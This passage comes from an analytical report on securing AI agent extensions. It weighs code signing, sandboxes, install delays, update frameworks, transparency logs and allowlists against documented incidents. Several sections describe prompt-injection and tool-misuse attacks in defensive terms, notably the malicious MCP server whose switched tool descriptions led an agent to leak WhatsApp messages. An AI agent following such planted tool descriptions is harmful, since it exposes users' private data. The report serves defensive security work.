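The attack on Cursor's marketplace shows how signatures can help establish who is responsible. The next day, OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported that the official extension had been compromised and that the malicious copy came from Open VSX. It named the Anthropic employee who owned the Open VSX listing and raised the possibility that he had been hacked. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) checked such early claims against the registries' records. According to Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026), Microsoft also had to confirm that its own marketplace had never carried the malware. Cursor published its full explanation two weeks later.

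If Anthropic had been signing its extensions, anyone with a copy of this one could have seen within seconds that it wasn't signed with Anthropic's key. Suspicion would have shifted from Anthropic's employee to the marketplace. Signatures would have helped less in the other investigations, because an impostor's signature identifies only a key, which is little more informative than the name of the account that uploaded the file.

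Signatures could also help remove many malicious extensions at once, because everything from one publisher is signed with the same key. But ClawHub could already do this with account names, and could have removed 90% of the packages that Antiy counted by banning two accounts. Antiy found 60 malicious packages from a single account still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. Signatures wouldn't have helped ClawHub identify who uploaded these packages, because it already had the account name.

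A signature is useful because it stays with a file after the file leaves the marketplace. When postmark-mcp disappeared from npm, the installed copies kept running. An agent that checked a list of blocked keys every time it started an extension could have disabled them, but a check only at installation would have missed them. Blocking the Paperclip impostor's key, however, wouldn't protect people who had copied the instructions into their own skills and signed those themselves.

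The argument that signing makes mass campaigns harder to run is an argument for identity checks, because anyone can make a new key for free. The ClawHub calculation suggests that these checks would work best with a limit on uploads.

### The case against mandatory signing

The main danger of signing is false reassurance. In seven of the nine incidents, the malicious extension would have carried a valid signature, and users might have trusted it more as a result. They already pay little attention to who published an extension. Koi found that several code editors recommended extensions under publisher names that nobody had claimed on Open VSX, so it claimed the names and uploaded empty placeholders. One, which was labeled as a placeholder and had no icon, got more than 500 installs, according to Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*.

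This objection applies mostly to how agents display signatures. An agent could reject files with a wrong signature and show nothing when the signature is valid. That would have protected Cursor's users without giving the Oura impostor a badge. Verified identity has to be shown, though, because it protects users only if they read the name.

Mandatory signing would also burden small authors, who make many skills for free. On Maven Central, 27% of signatures didn't verify. If skill authors made as many mistakes, an agent that strictly enforced signatures would reject many honest releases. Keyless signing would avoid some of these mistakes, but it requires authors to use a supported build service.

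Identity checks are more demanding for authors, who may have to show a passport and pay a fee. Some would probably give up, as critics of Android's developer verification fear. If half of the harmless skills on ClawHub had disappeared along with the ClawHavoc campaign, users would have lost 1,258 skills, and the malicious share of the rest would have been twice as high as if all the harmless skills had stayed.

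The table supports mandatory signatures better than mandatory identity checks. A signature would have stopped the attack on Claude Code without any identity check. Identity checks would only have slowed attackers who could afford to buy an identity. Signing also helps most with extensions that many people already trust, and publishers like Anthropic can easily manage a signing key. For a new skill by an unknown author such as Mira, a signature would mainly protect later updates.

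## What can cover the gaps that signing leaves?

Signing does little against publishers who write malware and sign it themselves. Other controls can limit what an extension can do, delay its installation, make a stolen key less useful, or disable a malicious extension after it is installed. The evidence is strongest for delaying installation. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, a one-day delay would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious package versions published with stolen credentials. But some malicious agent extensions went unnoticed for weeks, so users also need limits on what an extension can access.

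### Limits on what an extension may do

A permission system lists what an extension may do, such as read one folder or connect to one website, and a sandbox blocks everything else. These limits apply no matter who wrote the extension or how it reached the user. They reduce the harm malware can do, but they don't keep it out.

Mira's invoice script, for example, needs to read one folder and write one spreadsheet, but doesn't need the internet. If a thief added code to upload the invoices, the sandbox would block the connection.

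For MCP servers, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends a container or virtual machine where files are read-only except in chosen folders and network access is limited to a short list of approved addresses. The server should also not inherit passwords or keys from its host computer. Tomas would instead give each server its own narrow credential, so that someone who stole his email credential couldn't open his cloud storage. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) warns that an ordinary container is not a strong security boundary and recommends extra isolation.

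Users often have to set such limits themselves. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol doesn't require any isolation for local servers. Claude Code can isolate files and network connections, but users have to turn this on. The agent also supervises a skill's scripts poorly, because it normally sees only their output, not their source code.

*AgentBound* (2025) tested a tool that writes permission lists automatically, comparing its lists for 48 MCP servers with lists that people had written. Each list covered 17 capabilities, and the tool agreed with the human version on 787 of the 816 entries (96.4%). The 29 errors were spread across 20 lists, so only 28 of the 48 (58%) were completely right. Most of the errors were capabilities that people had included and the tool left out. If a sandbox strictly enforced the tool's lists, some of those servers would stop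 working properly, and frustrated users might turn the sandbox off.

Broad permissions also reveal little. When the researchers mapped the servers' needs to Android's permissions, 90.5% of the servers needed internet access, so a useful list would have to specify which addresses a server may contact.

Software can also check a skill against the permissions it declares before installation. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify does this and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills. Its reported score implies that it caught 250 of 270 malicious ones. However, Bhardwaj assembled the benchmark, and SkillFortify's data-flow analysis found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. A malicious skill can also stay within its declared permissions. postmark-mcp needed permission to send email, and a blind copy goes out through the same email service as the original.

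### Why are permissions hard to set for an agent?

Permissions that are harmless separately can become harmful when an agent combines them. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server had no access to WhatsApp, but its tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's messages. The server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. A sandbox around the malicious server would not have prevented the leak, because the agent fetched the messages itself.

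The NSA's other example involves only GitHub's MCP server, which could get permission to read and write all of a user's repositories. This let a malicious or compromised tool copy private files into a public repository. Reading private files and writing public ones are both ordinary tasks, and the danger comes from doing them in sequence. An agent with 20 extensions has 190 pairs that might interact badly.

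Similarly, a sandbox around the script in Mira's skill doesn't stop the agent from following a sentence in SKILL.md that tells it to email the invoices to a stranger. *SkillGuard* (2026) therefore proposes controlling what the agent does while it uses a skill. Its rules can allow or deny a capability and add conditions, such as limiting file access to the current workspace. The system could then forbid email during invoice work. But if Tomas asks the agent to total the invoices and email the result to his accountant, the system has to work out which email he wanted.

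Asking Tomas each time is imperfect, because people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading them. Better rules will require data on how agents use their access. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test environment for collecting this data, with ten real MCP servers for services such as email, files and cloud management. The environment records every request the servers send to outside services.

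### Waiting before installing a new release

Package managers can ignore any version younger than a set age. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), the update tool Renovate introduced a waiting period in 2019 because npm let publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. The idea originally had little to do with malware. Willison (2026) lists seven package managers that added or improved such a setting between September 2025 and February 2026, including npm, pnpm and pip.

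Waiting seven days before installing a new version would have kept out 40 of the 41 malicious versions that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. It is unknown when the registry removed the other one. The versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known time was 2.5 days. pnpm's rule against weaker provenance flagged only 17 of them. An earlier review by William Woodruff, which Nesbitt cites in *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

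These samples contain only attacks that somebody discovered, often on popular packages that many people watch. Agent and browser extensions have a more mixed record:

| Malicious extension | Time until discovery or removal | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| dforge-mcp | About 35 minutes | Enough | Enough |
| Nx Console | 36 minutes on Open VSX | Enough | Enough |
| Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | Enough, if the attacker couldn't falsify the release date | Enough, on the same condition |
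| Cyberhaven | About 23 hours | Barely enough | Enough |
| postmark-mcp | About 9 days | Too short | Too short |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | 3 weeks | Too short | Too short |
| Oura Ring impostor | About 2 months | Too short | Too short |
| ShadyPanda's five older extensions | More than a year | Too short | Too short |

A short wait before installing new releases would have protected users in all four cases where an attacker tampered with someone else's genuine extension, but in none of the cases where the publisher was dishonest from the start.

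The package managers' settings can cover an MCP server from npm, but not a skill that an agent copies from a Git repository. They also don't help when a skill links to a web page that changes later.

One objection is that waiting delays security fixes. Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security, points out in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* that a waiting period delays urgent fixes as well as attacks. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, avoids much of this problem by waiting three days for ordinary updates but not for security updates, as *The case for a cooldown* explains. The exception is safe only if someone other than the publisher decides what counts as a security update. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the wait by labeling malware as an urgent fix.

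pnpm has a different compromise. Its default wait is one day, but it still installs a newer version if no older one meets the request. Users who want a strict wait have to set it themselves.

Another objection is that waiting works only if other people install the release first and get hurt. This is partly true, since the first public reports of the Trust Wallet attack came from people who had lost money. But Socket flagged the malicious Axios release within six minutes, and a routine email alerted Nx Console's maintainer. Scanners and maintainers can detect malicious releases even if every user waits. Attackers could respond by making their malware stay inactive for longer, and GitHub acknowledges that a waiting period would do little to stop such malware.

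Even a quick response can come too late for people who install new versions immediately. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of the Nx build tools on npm. Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that npm removed them within about five hours, but the malware had already stolen passwords, keys or access tokens from thousands of developers. It also tried to use AI tools on the victims' computers to explore those systems. Anyone who had waited a day before installing the new versions would have avoided the malware.

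### Update systems that survive a stolen key

In 2008 an attacker used the signing system of Red Hat, a Linux company, to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote login program. Red Hat believed the key was safe, but it had no secure way to make users' computers stop trusting the signed files. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) discusses this case and presents The Update Framework, a design that requires several keys and uses them for different tasks.

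Suppose Mira maintains her skill with two colleagues, Jonas and Leila. Each of the three has a key, and Tomas's agent accepts a release only if at least two of them have signed it. A thief who steals Mira's key can't publish anything with it alone. If Leila loses her key, Mira and Jonas can still release a fix.

If a thief has an independent 5% chance of stealing each key in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of getting at least two is:

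3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

This is about a seventh of the risk with one key. Requiring both of two keys would cut the risk to 0.25%, but losing either key would stop all releases. The calculation fails if the team keeps all three keys on one laptop, because one theft could then expose all of them. Samuel and colleagues warn that small organizations may do this if they have too many keys to manage.

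The framework also separates four roles, each with its own keys and signed file:

| Role | Contents of its signed file | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Trusted keys for every role | Take over the whole system |
| Targets | Approved files and their hashes | Nothing immediately |
| Release | Current versions of the other lists | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | The newest release list | Hide updates until a list expires |

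(The thief is assumed to have enough keys to meet the role's threshold and to control what the user's computer downloads.)

An attacker without the root keys needs all three of the targets, release and timestamp keys to install malware. The timestamp key has to sign new files often, so it can be kept on a server, while the root keys stay offline. Holders of the root keys can also use them to replace stolen keys in the other roles.

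An operator can limit each author's authority too. In a prototype for PyPI, researchers gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role, so a thief with one developer's keys couldn't replace another developer's library. This required a 1.5-megabyte release list that changed with every new version. At the same size per item, a list of the 67,453 skills on ClawHub in May 2026 would be roughly 12 megabytes before compression.

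The Update Framework also protects against attacks that don't require a stolen key, such as sending the user a genuine file that isn't the one they wanted. It could have stopped the attack on Cursor's marketplace, where the attacker had no signing keys. It would help less if a build service signed files automatically. Samuel and colleagues treat anyone who can get arbitrary files signed as if they had the key, and TanStack's attackers could do this. To stop such an attack, at least one required signature would have to come from outside the build. Requiring more signatures doesn't help if a dishonest publisher holds all the keys.

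### Public logs of signatures and releases

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite. The log combines the hashes of all its entries, pair by pair, into a single hash, so any change to an old entry would change that hash. In a log with a million entries, proving that it includes a particular release takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

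Sigstore already runs such logs for keyless signatures. If Tomas's agent rejected every release that wasn't in a log, a thief couldn't send him a version of Mira's skill without leaving a public entry. Mira could use software that alerts her to new entries under her name. The email that exposed the Nx Console attack was a simpler version of such an alert. Independent observers also have to compare copies of the log, because a dishonest operator could show different versions to different people.

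A transparency log only helps people detect an attack, and somebody has to watch it. It wouldn't have exposed the malicious version of postmark-mcp, because the publisher knew about that version, but it would have kept a record after he deleted the package. Companies would also need a private log for internal extensions whose names they don't want to publish.

Web browsers provide a precedent. Santos-Grueiro notes that Chrome requires public logging of the certificates that identify websites. Browsers also once let a site pin its keys, but visitors could be locked out if the keys changed, and Chrome removed the feature. An agent that remembers each author's key would need a safe way to replace a key.

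### Independent rebuilding

Someone other than the publisher can build an extension from its public source and compare the result with the published file. A difference may reveal a hijacked build or a file that was never in the source, like the malware in the fake Oura Ring server's archive. The comparison might also have exposed the TanStack attack if the second build had not reused the contaminated files.

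Comparing builds works only if two honest builds produce identical files. Dates, tool versions and changes made during the build can cause harmless differences. A skill made of text and scripts is easier to check because it hardly needs building, so a marketplace can compare its files directly with those in the repository. Malicious source code will pass the comparison because it produces the same malware each time.

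Rebuilding could also help with remote MCP servers, whose code users can't see. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends remote attestation, in which special hardware isolates a server and reports a signed measurement of the program it runs. If independent builders had published the expected measurement for Mira's server, Tomas's agent could refuse to connect after she changed the code. This requires suitable hardware and public source code. It doesn't fix flaws in the program or stop every physical attack on the hardware.

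### Disabling installed extensions remotely

An agent could check a list of blocked extensions each time it starts one, which would have stopped the installed copies of postmark-mcp. Google can already disable Chrome extensions remotely. Such controls work against any route of attack, but only after someone has discovered the malware.

Warnings about revoked extensions also have to reach the agent, and Samuel and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a user's connection may be able to withhold them. A revocation list with an expiry date would let the agent notice that it had stopped receiving updates. A sandbox also helps, because malware with full access to the computer could turn off the expiry check.

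Remote removal can't recover stolen passwords, and it may leave files behind, as uninstalling the malicious Claude Code extension did. It also gives the operator considerable power, and a mistake or break-in could disable useful extensions for everyone. Letting users override a block would limit that power, but malware authors could then try to persuade users to override it.

### Lists of approved extensions

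An employer or agent maker can keep a list of extensions it has reviewed and allow only those. This addresses unknown publishers and impostors, as well as malicious updates if the list names exact versions. The NSA suggests that organizations keep their own internal registry, apply their strictest code review to MCP servers and choose projects that are still maintained. It also warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without further approval.

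There is little evidence on how well such lists work, and their quality depends on the reviewers. For example, the maintainers of a popular collection accepted AIR's test skill. Thorough review also takes time. For a company with 40 approved extensions, each updated monthly, reviewing each update for one hour would take 480 hours a year.

Because reviewing takes time, it favours large publishers. A reviewer can save time by approving one big company's package instead of ten small ones, and a well-known publisher can answer questions and provide support. Anthropic's "Verified" review already favours connectors that seem highly useful to its customers. Operators could reduce this bias by publishing their criteria, reserving some reviews for small authors and letting users install other extensions in a strict sandbox. An employer's list is less of a threat to small authors than an agent maker's,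 because it affects only one organization.

### What does official guidance ask for?

Several bodies published guidance on agents and their extensions in 2026, but they don't all mean the same thing by signing. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved its recommendations in January. In May, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. The NSA published its own advice on MCP the same month. OWASP, a non-profit group that writes security standards, lists ten risks of skills in its draft *Agentic Skills Top10 v0.5*. It released version 1.0 on 17 August, according to *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*.

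| Guidance | Request about signing | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | "mandatory code signing verification for all MCP servers before installation" | The server's code |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | "Require cryptographic signing for authorised commands and instructions" | Commands to agents |
| NSA | "Sign and verify MCP messages" | Messages between agents and servers |
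| OWASP draft | "Signing, registry scanning" against malicious skills | The skill |

Only the coalition and OWASP ask for the kind of signature that Mira puts on her archive. A signature on a message shows that nobody altered it in transit, but the malicious server in the WhatsApp experiment could have signed its own messages. OWASP's advice makes sense mainly because it pairs signing with scanning, so a signature can show that the user's file is the one the scanner checked. OWASP writes that "No single control is sufficient".

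The coalition goes furthest, because it also wants organizations to block all unsigned or unverified code from running. A company can impose that rule on its own computers, but applying it to everyone would shut out authors who don't sign. For third-party tools, the six agencies instead recommend that organizations keep an approved list of tools and versions, check it regularly, and give each agent only the privileges its task requires.
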